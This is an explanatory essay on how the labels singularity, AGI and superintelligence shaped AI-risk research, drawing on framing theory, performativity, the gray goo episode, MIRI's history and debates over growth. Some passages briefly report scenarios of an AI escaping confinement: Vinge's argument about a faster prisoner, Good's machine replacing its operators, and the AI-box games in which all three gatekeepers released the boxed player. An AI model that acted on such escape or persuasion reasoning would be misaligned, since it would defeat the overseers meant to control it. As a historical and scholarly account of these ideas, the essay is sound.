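# How the terms singularity, AGI and superintelligence shaped research on AI risk

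## How a name can steer research

Researchers on AI risk study how advanced AI could do large-scale harm, up to human extinction, and how people might prevent it. Singularity, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are three names for the future they have tried to prepare for. Critics of the field, and some people inside it, have argued that these names affected which dangers researchers studied and funders paid for. This is plausible, since people respond to wording, but hard to establish, because the names came into use alongside arguments, donors and better machines that could also have affected those choices.

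The *singularity* is a predicted point at which technological change, usually driven by greater-than-human intelligence, becomes too fast or strange for present models to describe. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can handle about the range of intellectual tasks humans can, rather than only one, such as playing chess. *Superintelligence*, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field. Definitions of AGI differ, and some overlap with superintelligence. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025), for example, includes systems that might surpass people as well as match them. None of the three terms strictly requires a sudden break, a single machine or a godlike being. AGI could arrive by small steps, and a superintelligence could be a large organisation of separate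 programs.

A few dates place them:

- **1958:** The mathematician Stanisław Ulam, in a tribute to John von Neumann, recalls a conversation about an approaching "singularity" in human history.
- **1965:** The statistician I. J. Good describes an "intelligence explosion", a runaway sequence of improvement that would start with a machine able to design better machines.
- **1993:** The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge publishes an essay predicting a "technological singularity".
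- **1997:** The physicist Mark Gubrud uses the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a paper on nanotechnology and security.
- **2000:** Eliezer Yudkowsky and others found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes the book *Superintelligence*.
- **2018:** OpenAI publishes a charter that states its mission in terms of AGI.
- **2025:** Meta names a new AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs.
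- **2026:** Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, proposes "social singularity" for the upheaval that people might cause merely by expecting the technological one.

### Frames, promises and national visions

Scholars developed the tools for studying this kind of question in work on other subjects, mostly news reporting, nuclear power and financial markets. The most familiar tool is framing. The sociologist Erving Goffman argued in *Frame Analysis* (1974) that people need some idea of what is going on before they can act, and that they get it by fitting the situation to a pattern they already know. In 1993 the communication scholar Robert Entman turned this idea into a method for studying texts. He defined framing as selecting some aspects of a matter and making them salient. A writer who supplies a full frame defines a problem, names its cause, passes a moral judgement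 and recommends a remedy.

Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American news. A reporter using it treated a distant civil war as a problem, traced it to communist rebels, condemned them as aggressors and implied that American support for the other side was the natural response. Another reporter could have covered the same war as a quarrel over land. Entman was describing whole news stories, though, and a label of one or two words is too short to state a cause and a remedy. If a label frames anything, it does so by reminding readers of a longer story they have met elsewhere, which is one reason to be careful about attributing the story's effects to the label.

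A new field needs money for laboratories before it has anything to sell, so it has to raise that money on promises. The sociology of expectations studies these promises. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that they matter most at this early stage, when backers must keep investing in something that has yet to show any practical use. Harro van Lente, whose 1993 thesis helped to start this area of study, described how a promise becomes an obligation. Once enough people accept that a technology is coming, an engineer or a ministry that ignores it has to justify doing so. Moore's law is an example. Gordon Moore forecast in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. Chip makers came to plan around the forecast because each assumed that its competitors would meet it, and the industry eventually wrote the schedule into shared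 roadmaps.

Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) drew this work together in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, summarises their mechanism as a loop in which a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make it more likely that somebody will fulfil the promise. Fulfilment may still be unlikely. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers formed in 2002, points out that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to what eventually happens.

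Belsunces Gonçalves, drawing on work by van Lente and two colleagues, writes that technologies with vague or generic uses attract more varied expectations than narrowly defined ones, and that they recover better from disappointment because their backers can move on to another application. If so, a vague label helps people raise money.

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim studied the promises that countries, rather than research fields, attach to technology. They use the term *sociotechnical imaginary* for a shared vision of a desirable future that science and technology are supposed to make attainable. Institutions sustain this vision and act it out in public. Their 2009 paper, *Containing the Atom*, compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a potentially runaway technology that needed "containment". In South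 Korea the dominant vision was "atoms for development". Jasanoff and Kim argue that these visions led the two countries to react very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the spread of the anti-nuclear movement.

The two countries had much the same technology, which makes the comparison attractive, but they differed in wealth, energy supply and, for much of the period, form of government. Any of these differences could explain much of the result.

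Barkett extends the idea from states to companies in a close reading of essays that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2024. He acknowledges that close reading can show how a picture of the future is built up in a text, but that finding out whether it persuaded any readers requires other methods and data. Much of the writing about the connotations of AI terms also lacks evidence about their effect on readers.

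### Performativity

Performativity is the capacity of a description or prediction to change what it describes. It is the most ambitious of these ideas and the one its users most often apply too broadly. The word comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet, not reporting one. Austin first separated such utterances from statements of fact, but he later abandoned the distinction because stating a fact is also doing something, such as warning or reminding.

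Austin distinguished between saying something meaningful, the act that saying it counts as by convention, and the effects it has on those who hear it. *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?* (Ortmann, 2026) gives the example of an epidemiologist who asserts that the reproduction number of a disease is above one. By convention, the assertion may count as a warning to ministers. If citizens then change their behaviour, that change is an effect of the assertion.

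In 1998 the sociologist Michel Callon claimed that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy" instead of observing it. MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, divided this broad claim into weaker and stronger versions, which need different amounts of evidence. His main case is a formula for pricing options, which are contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published the theory in 1973, the year the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened.

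| Grade | What has to be true | In the options market |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | People in the market use the theory | Traders carried sheets of prices computed from the formula |
| Effective | Their use of it makes a difference to what happens | Economic theory helped to restore the legitimacy of derivatives trading |
| Barnesian | Their use of it makes the world more like the theory | Prices moved closer to those the formula gives |
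| Counterperformative | Their use of it makes the world less like the theory | Hedging based on option theory may have deepened the 1987 crash, after which prices departed from the formula |

"Barnesian" performativity is named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, who stressed how much of social life validates itself. If an absolute monarch designates Robin Hood an outlaw, he is one. A pricing formula does not become accurate just because someone declares it so, and the evidence for its effect had to come from market history. In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) concluded that the formula succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it for arbitrage (profiting from price discrepancies), rather than because it described a pattern already in the prices. In the opposite case, which MacKenzie and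 Bamford describe in *Counterperformativity*, using a model produces the events that contradict it. They insist that a model's failure alone does not qualify.

MacKenzie does not think that just any formula could have become true because traders used it. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published prices twice as high as they should have been, traders who relied on them would have systematically lost money to others who took the other side of the trade, and the formula would not have lasted. Using a misleading name for a research field causes no such losses, so the name could in principle survive for decades.

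Economists and sociologists have criticized the idea on opposite grounds. Foss (2006), in *Pomo Periscope VI*, argues that theories change reality only to the extent that they explain and improve it. He also calls counterperformativity an ad hoc rescue, since it lets believers count failed predictions as support for the thesis. MacKenzie concedes a fair amount of the first objection in his algebra example. The second is a useful warning for the study of AI terms, because a claim about a word's power can't be tested if fulfilled and failed prophecies both count as proof.

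In *MacKenzie's Engine*, Healy (2006) argues nearly the opposite. People produce markets by acting together, so of course their ideas affect the result. Healy argues that performativity in this weak sense is true of every social practice and not very interesting.

The philosopher Uskali Mäki objected to borrowing the word "performativity" from Austin. Saying "I bet" under the right conditions is betting, he argued, whereas publishing a theory at most causes some change in a market. Ortmann replies that Austin's scheme always allowed for such effects, and proposes singling out the cases in which a claim affects its subject in a way that bears on whether the claim is true. For example, an economist who announces that a bank is unstable may well make it unstable, but astronomers who reclassify Pluto don't change Pluto.

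Ortmann also finds a weakness in MacKenzie's scale. Traders are part of the market, so when they adopt a new model they already change the market a little, which blurs the line between mere use and effective use. Research labels have the same problem, since a scientist who starts writing "AGI" in grant applications has changed at least the applications. It is worth testing whether the list of research problems changed too, which would count as effective use on MacKenzie's scale. The claim that talk of AGI also helped bring AGI nearer is Barnesian and needs its own evidence.

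### The case of gray goo

The term "gray goo", from nanotechnology, is an unusually well-documented example because the man who coined it later explained in print why he regretted it. The engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced the term in *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book about machines that would build products atom by atom. He feared that readers would be so taken with the benefits that they would overlook the dangers, so he spent two paragraphs and a note on a worst case, gray goo, in which self-copying machines get out of control and consume the living world.

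Drexler used the term "grey goo" to convey that replicators could outcompete all other life and still be less inspiring than crabgrass, not to describe their colour or texture.

*Omni*, a mass-circulation magazine, picked up the phrase "gray goo" that November, but widespread alarm came much later. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who had read Drexler's book, published an essay in *Wired* suggesting that society might have to give up certain technologies, possibly including nanotechnology. The science writer Philip Ball complained that gray goo was everywhere after Joy's essay. Some environmental groups wanted a moratorium on nanotechnology, and Lord Sainsbury, the British science minister, admitted that gray goo was his main worry about the field.

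In March 2003, Phillips (2003) asked in *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* whether scare stories would stifle nanotechnology at birth. A month later, Prince Charles voiced concerns about its environmental and social risks. *Nanotech Un-gooed!* (2003), a bulletin from the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, reported that the phrase "grey goo" had appeared on tabloid front pages across the English-speaking world.

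Drexler tried to take back the term "grey goo" in 2004. In June, he and Chris Phoenix published a technical paper arguing that factories without any self-copying parts would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require. Drexler also said that year that he wished he had never used the term.

Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, argued that fear of a grey goo accident had crowded out the danger he now thought most serious, which was what people might deliberately do with powerful manufacturing in a world of economic and strategic competition. A wide range of almost unrelated fields had also taken the name "nanotechnology", and their effort to avoid association with grey goo had led scientists to deny, wrongly in his view, that his original idea could work at all. He suggested, surely correctly,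 that the scenario would have had a lower profile if he had named it "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication".

The evidence supports him on public debate. A minister worried mainly about one scenario out of many, and the tabloids put that scenario on their front pages after a prince spoke about nanotechnology's risks in general. Some research also followed. In 2000 Robert Freitas, a specialist in medical nanotechnology, answered Joy with the first quantitative study of how replicators might consume the biosphere. In July 2004 the Royal Society addressed self-replicating machines in a report on nanotechnology, saying they were too far in the future to concern regulators.

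The phrase did not deprive the field as a whole of funding. During the 2003 headlines, the ETC Group, a critic of the industry, described nanotechnology as one of the best-funded new technologies in the world. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* attributes the excitement in industry and universities to incremental and evolutionary work, such as better solid-state lasers and capsules for targeted drug delivery, none of which involves replicators.

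The term "grey goo" may have hurt the small part of nanotechnology that Drexler cared about. But chemists had a separate reason to stay away from that part. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that machines like those Drexler described could not work. It would be hard now to separate the effect of his objection from the effect of the term.

There are three reasons to be somewhat cautious about Drexler's account. First, his own programme was the one that lost out. Second, the phrase circulated for fourteen years before it alarmed any ministers. The change came in 2000, when a well-known technologist made an argument in a widely read magazine. Third, when Drexler imagined doing things over, he changed the description as well as the name. He would have described desktop-scale factories from the start, instead of a process modelled on biology, so that readers would picture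 a machine that stays in place, like an office printer. If the public's idea of swarms came from the description, a duller name would have helped much less than he supposed.

### Testing a claim about a label

A research agenda is a group's or funder's stated set of problems to work on. Anyone who claims that a label shaped such an agenda should be able to answer three questions.

1. Do people take from the word something that its definition leaves out?
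2. After a group adopted the word, did its choice of problems or grants move towards that suggestion?
3. Where people worked on the same subject under another word, did they do different work?

The question about connotation is the easiest to answer, by survey or by reading, and much commentary doesn't go beyond it. It still has to come first, because an idea may already be part of the definition, as great ability is part of the definition of superintelligence. In that case, any effect on research comes from the concept, and the choice of word hardly matters.

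The question about timing corresponds to MacKenzie's before-and-after comparison of markets and has the same weakness, which he admits. A change in the expected direction is consistent with the claim but does not prove it, since something else in the same years may have caused the change.

Comparing groups that used different words is the closest thing to an experiment, but people choose their words. A researcher who expects AI to change society slowly will probably avoid "singularity", and would have studied slow changes anyway. The most informative cases are therefore those where the same people switched words or somebody else imposed a word on them. There is no such case for gray goo, because Drexler only thought of a duller name eighteen years later, when it was too late to replace the original.

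Even good answers to all three questions leave room for other explanations. One is that the arguments shaped the research more than the names did. I. J. Good's 1965 argument about machines that design better machines gives anyone who accepts it a reason to worry about a rapid jump in ability. Good used neither "singularity" nor "superintelligence"; his term was "ultraintelligent machine". One way to test this explanation is to restate the argument in plain language and see whether the same research problems follow. If they do, the label contributed little except publicity, though publicity matters because researchers have to come across an argument before it can convince them.

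People may also have picked the label to suit an agenda they already had, as happened with "nanotechnology". Drexler introduced the word for machines that make atomically precise products, but it came to cover work in optics, materials and drug delivery that owed very little to his vision. The order of events matters here because a name cannot have produced a list of problems that is older than the name, although it may have helped the list survive or attract researchers.

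The hardest explanation to rule out is a common cause. For example, Mirowski and Nik-Khah, two historians of economics whom MacKenzie cites, in effect suggest that the celebrated use of game theory in American radio spectrum auctions was an "empty gloss" on a process that would have had essentially the same outcome without it. In AI, one striking advance or one rich donor could make a word fashionable and bring funding to the research it describes in the same year. Comparing research before and after the word caught on would then wrongly attribute the new research to the word. The remedy, where the record allows it, is to compare groups that saw the same technical advances and drew on the same donors but used different names for the subject.

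## The singularity and the expectation of a sudden break

People expected technology to accelerate towards a limit long before anyone called that limit a singularity. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal output and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general. He later extended the law to thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Most accounts of the movement, which usually begin with one sentence in an obituary, leave Adams out, as Fisher and Severini (2025) note in *Making AI Inevitable*.

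### From an obituary to a bestseller

After von Neumann died in February 1957, the American Mathematical Society asked Ulam to write about him. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation they had about how technology and ways of living were changing ever faster. These changes seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

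Ulam doesn't date the conversation or make clear who used the word. He quotes von Neumann directly in the preceding remark but paraphrases here, so "singularity" may well be Ulam's own term. Nothing in the passage concerns thinking machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function takes almost every possible value. If Ulam intended the mathematical sense, he meant that the future would become unpredictable, not that anything would become infinite.

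The argument about machines came from Good (1965), who did not use the word "singularity". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good was mainly interested in a theory of how groups of neurons work, but people remember a short passage about machIntelligence. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

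Good was hopeful about this, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. But he also took the proviso seriously. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Good explaining in 1970 why an off switch might not help. The machine could recommend its own operators, recommend paying them well, and later replace them with robots. People would therefore have to watch its "motivation". Good also called for an association to study the problem, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He had put a central worry of later AI safety research in print twelve years before Vinge first spoke of a "technological singularity".

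Vinge remembered first using the term "singularity" on a panel in 1982, and he put it into print the following January in *Omni*. In the passage, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". This concerned him as a novelist because he couldn't set an intelligible story more than a century ahead unless a nuclear war held back progress in between.

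In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) cited Ulam's sentence as a precursor but thought von Neumann seemed to be describing ordinary progress that becomes too advanced to follow. For Vinge, the cause had to be a mind smarter than a human one. He expected such a mind within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, he explained the name by saying that things are "completely unknowable" beyond that point.

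The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a much larger public with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), using it for a more orderly process. As Fisher and Severini describe his argument, any single technology grows fast, levels off in an S-shaped curve and gives way to a successor with a steeper curve. Together, these curves form a steady exponential, which Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns and traces back to the Big Bang. According to LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI risk has taken place, he dates the singularity to 2045. Vinge had used the word for the point where forecasting stops, but Kurzweil forecast past it, to a time when intelligence spreads out from Earth and saturates the universe.

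### Three meanings and two curves

By 2007 "singularity" referred to several incompatible predictions, and Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were mashing them into "Singularity paste". He sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so past experience understates what is coming | Progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil, among others |
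| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict what such a mind would do without being at least as smart | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make minds that are smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, up to physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Extending today's computing trend past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict what 2099 will be like contradicts the event horizon, because it requires predicting what a superhuman mind will do. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, since progress should depart from the old trend once machines take over the research. Yudkowsky wrongly credited Vinge with coining the word and took the event horizon to be its original meaning. But Ulam's sentence describes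 ever faster progress, which is at least as close to accelerating change as to the event horizon.

Some simple mathematics shows where the idea of a sudden break comes from. Let x stand for technological ability and suppose that it grows in proportion to its present level:

dx/dt = kx, which gives x = x0·e^(kt)

This is exponential growth. It doubles at fixed intervals and never becomes infinite. Now suppose that ability grows in proportion to its square:

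dx/dt = kx², which gives x = x0/(1 − k·x0·t)

The denominator is zero at t = 1/(k·x0), where x has no finite value. This is hyperbolic growth, and mathematicians call that point a finite-time singularity. With x0 = 1 and k = 0.05 a year, the two curves are as follows.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 2.7 | 200 |
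| 20 | 2.7 | no finite value |

The hyperbola doubles in ten years, then in five, then in two and a half. For the first decade, the curves would be hard to tell apart using rough data. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so some limit missing from the equation must take effect before year 20.

Suppose that machines do all the work of speeding up machines, and that each year of their working time raises their speed by the same percentage. Their speed then grows exponentially in working time. But a machine running x times as fast does x years of work in one calendar year, so in calendar time its speed grows at a rate of kx², where k is a constant. The philosopher David Chalmers called this a "speed explosion" in 2010 and distinguished it from Good's intelligence explosion, in which the machines become more intelligent as well as faster.

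In the accelerating change view, Kurzweil's curve is an exponential, not a hyperbola. An exponential has no special point, since any stretch looks like any other after a change of scale. Someone therefore has to decide which level of ability counts as the singularity before using the curve to date it. The event horizon view doesn't depend on a curve. It requires only that machines come to exceed human intelligence, which they could do even if progress were gradual and linear.

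The intelligence explosion is the idea that comes closest to requiring hyperbolic growth. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear chain reaction in which each fission triggers more than one other. If each improvement triggers 1.1 more and every round takes equally long, each round is ten per cent bigger than the last, which is exponential growth. Growth becomes hyperbolic only if the rounds get shorter, as Yudkowsky expects them to once research runs at the speed of transistors. Even then, he expects physical limits to end it. His argument requires the fastest growth to be over before people can respond, and sufficiently fast exponential growth would also meet that requirement.

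The mathematical image adds a date on which everything happens at once, which none of the three arguments strictly requires. Vinge had written in 1993 of an "exponential runaway", perhaps in the blink of an eye, but in notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) explained that he meant a place where some regularity is lost, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". He also separated the singularity from the speed of *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people may argue afterwards about when it began. A hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning. Vinge listed Kurzweil's book under soft takeoff.

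Some readers pictured the singularity as an instant. The dictionary quotes a *New Yorker* writer who in 2011 described Kurzweil's singularity as "the 'Matrix' moment", a poor summary of a book about smooth curves. Yudkowsky lamented a fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", which people invented after reading a blog post about a newspaper article about the singularity. These anecdotes can't show how common the misreading was.

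### Vinge's essay as a research agenda

If present models fail beyond some point, nobody can usefully plan for life after it, so any useful work has to concern the period before it. Vinge's 1993 essay roughly follows this reasoning. He first dismisses prevention, arguing that every advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a government that forbids it only ensures that someone else achieves it first.

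Vinge then rejects the argument by Drexler, the nanotechnologist, that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. He asks the reader to imagine being a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. One minute for the jailers would be almost two years for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. Vinge calls a mind like this, which is human but faster, "weak superhumanity". He thinks a better kind of mind would be even harder to hold, and that speed alone wouldn't produce one, just as a thousand years of extra running time would give a dog's mind no human insight. He also thinks that building rules into the machine would fail, because any rules strict enough to be effective would make it less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival.

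What remains is the freedom "to establish initial conditions", and Vinge compares the task to nudging an avalanche. His proposed nudge was intelligence amplification, which means using computers to extend human minds instead of replacing them. He listed projects that a computer science department of 1993 could have started:

- programs that combine human intuition with machine search on hard optimisation problems
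- chess tournaments for teams of a person and a computer
- decision-support systems in which the user guides the program as well as the reverse
- office networks that make a team more effective than its members
- the internet, treated as a single tool made of people and machines

Further off, he suggested nerve-to-chip links for artificial limbs and experiments on animal embryos whose brains would develop alongside simulated neural circuits.

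Most of the work on this agenda began before Vinge linked it to the singularity, although the idea that the future is unknowable beyond that point gave a reason to work on what comes before. Vinge wrote that intelligence amplification was proceeding naturally and that its developers mostly didn't recognise it for what it was. He grouped existing projects under a new purpose and hoped to find a clearly safer path among them. He admitted that he had not found one, because amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and people carry an evolutionary history of deadly competition that a machine built from scratch might lack.

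The singularity metaphor implies that people cannot foresee what comes after it, yet much of the last part of Vinge's essay describes minds that would exist then. They would copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech. The essay's arguments about competition and confinement are closest to later research on AI risk, and neither depends on the term "singularity". Good had reached a similar conclusion about the off switch in 1970 by reasoning only from the machine's intelligence.

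### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky treated the singularity as something to build. He began writing about how to program a superhuman AI in 1998, published "The Plan to Singularity" in January 2000, and founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins that July. He planned to start with a *seed AI*, a program of modest ability that could understand and rewrite its own code and so begin the improvements that Good had described. According to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's official purpose was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2001 it started work on a programming language for this purpose, Flare, which it cancelled in 2003.

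*Friendly AI* was Yudkowsky's term for AI with goals that are good for people and stay that way as the AI rewrites itself. His *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) discussed the idea at length. Around the same time, he came to see that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, however intelligent it was. So the institute, which had set out to bring about the singularity, increasingly worked on how people could survive one. It kept the same name for both projects, which counts against the idea that the word "singularity" dictated either of them.

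The premise of rapid self-improvement makes the goals of a single machine the natural thing to study. If one program could overtake the rest of the world in days, nobody would have time to correct it, and the goals it started with would determine the outcome. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper on *coherent extrapolated volition* proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and should act where those wishes agree. That specification makes sense for a machine that will act on behalf of everybody, though it would be strange for one product among thousands.

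The institute tested Vinge's claim about confinement, though only as a game. In three matches in 2002 and 2005, Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a box and his opponents played its gatekeeper. All three let him out. Three matches between enthusiasts are weak evidence about a real machine, but they show that a person can persuade a forewarned gatekeeper to release them.

The word "singularity" may have been most useful for attracting people and money. The Singularity Institute held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford in May 2006 and then ran one every year until 2012. These conferences later played a part in DeepMind's search for funding. Investor Peter Thiel matched up to $100,000 of donations in a "Singularity Challenge" over the winter of 2005–06, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans matched up to $125,000 five years later. It is not known whether these donors would have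 given to an institute with a less striking name. LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started in 2009, also brought in recruits, though many of them came for essays on rationality.

The disagreement that mattered most for research was about how suddenly change would come and how concentrated it would be. In November and December 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. Both expected very fast change eventually. Yudkowsky thought it would be abrupt and local, with one project's AI improving itself until it was far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected change to be more gradual and spread across many organisations.

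These two views call for different work. If Yudkowsky was right, everything depended on the design of the first machine, and people had to get it right in advance. If Hanson was right, there would be many systems, trading and competing, and people could learn from early failures and adjust laws and institutions as they went. "Singularity" covers both futures, so the debate needed narrower terms. Researchers have since also separated the idea of an intelligence explosion from that of a fast takeoff. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but predicts a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky has come to think that ordinary improvements by human engineers might produce dangerous leaps before self-improvement gets going.

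### The renaming of 2013

In January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The same people, working on the same subject, exchanged one word for another, which has no parallel in the history of gray goo.

- **November 2011:** Luke Muehlhauser, the compiler of the timeline of early arguments, becomes executive director. Admirers later credit him with making the institute more professional.
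- **May 2012:** Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell publishes his reasons for not recommending the institute to donors.
- **11–18 November 2012:** Four researchers, including Yudkowsky and Christiano, hold a technical workshop on logic and probability.
- **6 December 2012:** Singularity University, a training organisation that Kurzweil co-founded, announces that it has bought the Summit.
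- **30 January 2013:** The institute announces its new name.
- **April 2013:** Muehlhauser announces that the institute will do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. A second workshop takes place.

The sale explains the timing of the name change. MIRI told its supporters that it had agreed to the change as part of the deal, to avoid confusion with Singularity University. Supporters discussing it online reported that strangers who heard "Singularity Institute" thought of Kurzweil, and that journalists mixed up the two organisations.

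The institute did consider connotation when it chose the new name. In its market research, researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also advised a very general name, since an organisation's activities can change. MIRI gave no figures and was defending a decision it had already made, but this is still direct testimony that the old name could put off the people it wanted to hire. MIRI added that the new name reflected "our shifting priorities toward more technical research".

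The institute's shift to technical work began before it changed its name. The first workshop came before both the sale and the new name, and MIRI's *March Newsletter* describes it as "what we now call" the first MIRI workshop. The institute had also handed its rationality training to a separate organisation. The sale removed the conferences from its work, and the media director left in January because of the sale and a change in communications strategy. The new name probably made the shift easier to complete, by removing something that embarrassed recruits, but it didn't cause the shift.

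Participants in the November workshop studied how a formal system can reason about its own reliability. One obstacle is Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent system of the usual kind can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. This is a difficulty for a machine that designs its successor, because the machine should be able to rely on the successor's proofs without redoing each one. The participants showed that a system which assigns probabilities to statements can avoid many of the classic paradoxes of self-reference. MIRI hoped that a similar approach would get around Löb's theorem, but had not yet tried it.

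Few researchers would choose this as their first problem in AI safety unless they expected machines to build better machines. The institute had dropped the word "singularity" but kept the idea of an intelligence explosion, and it told supporters that its mission was unchanged. In the same year Yudkowsky published a long paper that treats Good's idea as a question about returns, or how much more intelligent a mind becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. That is a better research question than when the singularity will come, because researchers can look for evidence in the history of evolution, computing and economics.

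### The argument over growth

Academic philosophers were slow to take up the question. In 2010, Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* set out the argument in three premises. The first is that there will be human-level AI. The second is that if there is human-level AI, there will be AI that exceeds that level. The third is that if there is AI beyond the human level, there will in time be AI as far above us as we are above mice. Chalmers qualified each step with "absent defeaters", such as a war or a collective decision not to build it. The argument rests on the *proportionality thesis* that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If returns diminish instead, each generation may improve less on the last, and progress may level off.

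The philosopher David Thorstad argues against a fast takeoff in particular. He disputes the hypothesis that self-improving machines will *quickly* become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In the working paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions behind this hypothesis "scientifically implausible". In the journal version, Thorstad (2024) softened this to "undersupported". That claim is easier to defend because it leaves open that growth might be explosive and puts the burden of proof on those who expect it.

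Thorstad's criticism shows how much Bostrom's argument depends on a small step. Bostrom says that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its *recalcitrance*, or resistance to improvement. According to an online *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom argues from trends in hardware and software that machine intelligence has been doubling about every 18 months. If human effort was roughly constant over that time, recalcitrance must have fallen in proportion to 1/x as intelligence, x, rose. If the machine then supplies the effort in proportion to its own intelligence, the growth rate is proportional to x divided by 1/x, or x², which makes the growth hyperbolic.

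Thorstad denies the trend. He argues that hardware has improved exponentially for fifty years but the intelligence of the systems running on it has not kept pace, so each further gain has required more computing power than the last. If so, recalcitrance has been rising. The dispute is over the exponent p in a model where ability x grows at a rate proportional to x^p. Any p above 1 gives a finite-time singularity, and any p below 1 gives growth slower than exponential. The date is very sensitive to p. With the same starting values as before, the singularity arrives in year 20 if p = 2 and in year 200 if p = 1.1.

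Both sides face the difficulty that intelligence has no natural unit. On the usual chess rating scale, for example, every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds of winning. The same machine can therefore double in ability every 18 months by one measure and show diminishing returns by another.

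Other critics say Thorstad conflates a sudden takeoff with a slower one that is still hyperbolic. They cite work by the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who avoid the problem of units by modelling economic output. If AI can do most economically useful work, people can accumulate workers as they accumulate machines, and a larger AI workforce also finds more new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu use a number, α, for the returns on inputs that people can accumulate, where α = 1 means that doubling those inputs doubles output. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* explains, they find hyperbolic growth with α as low as 0.68, because the new ideas make up for the diminishing returns.

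The foundation objects that this takes "a few mammoth assumptions", the first being that the spread of new knowledge can completely offset diminishing returns. Defenders of Thorstad point out that he never treated diminishing returns as decisive, only as one of his five reasons for doubt. Anyone can overcome them on paper by assuming stronger growth, but he wants an argument for that assumption. That seems a fair request, and the debate has moved from the word "singularity" to quantities that laboratories could in principle measure as AI takes over more of their work.

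### Recursive self-improvement, 2025–2026

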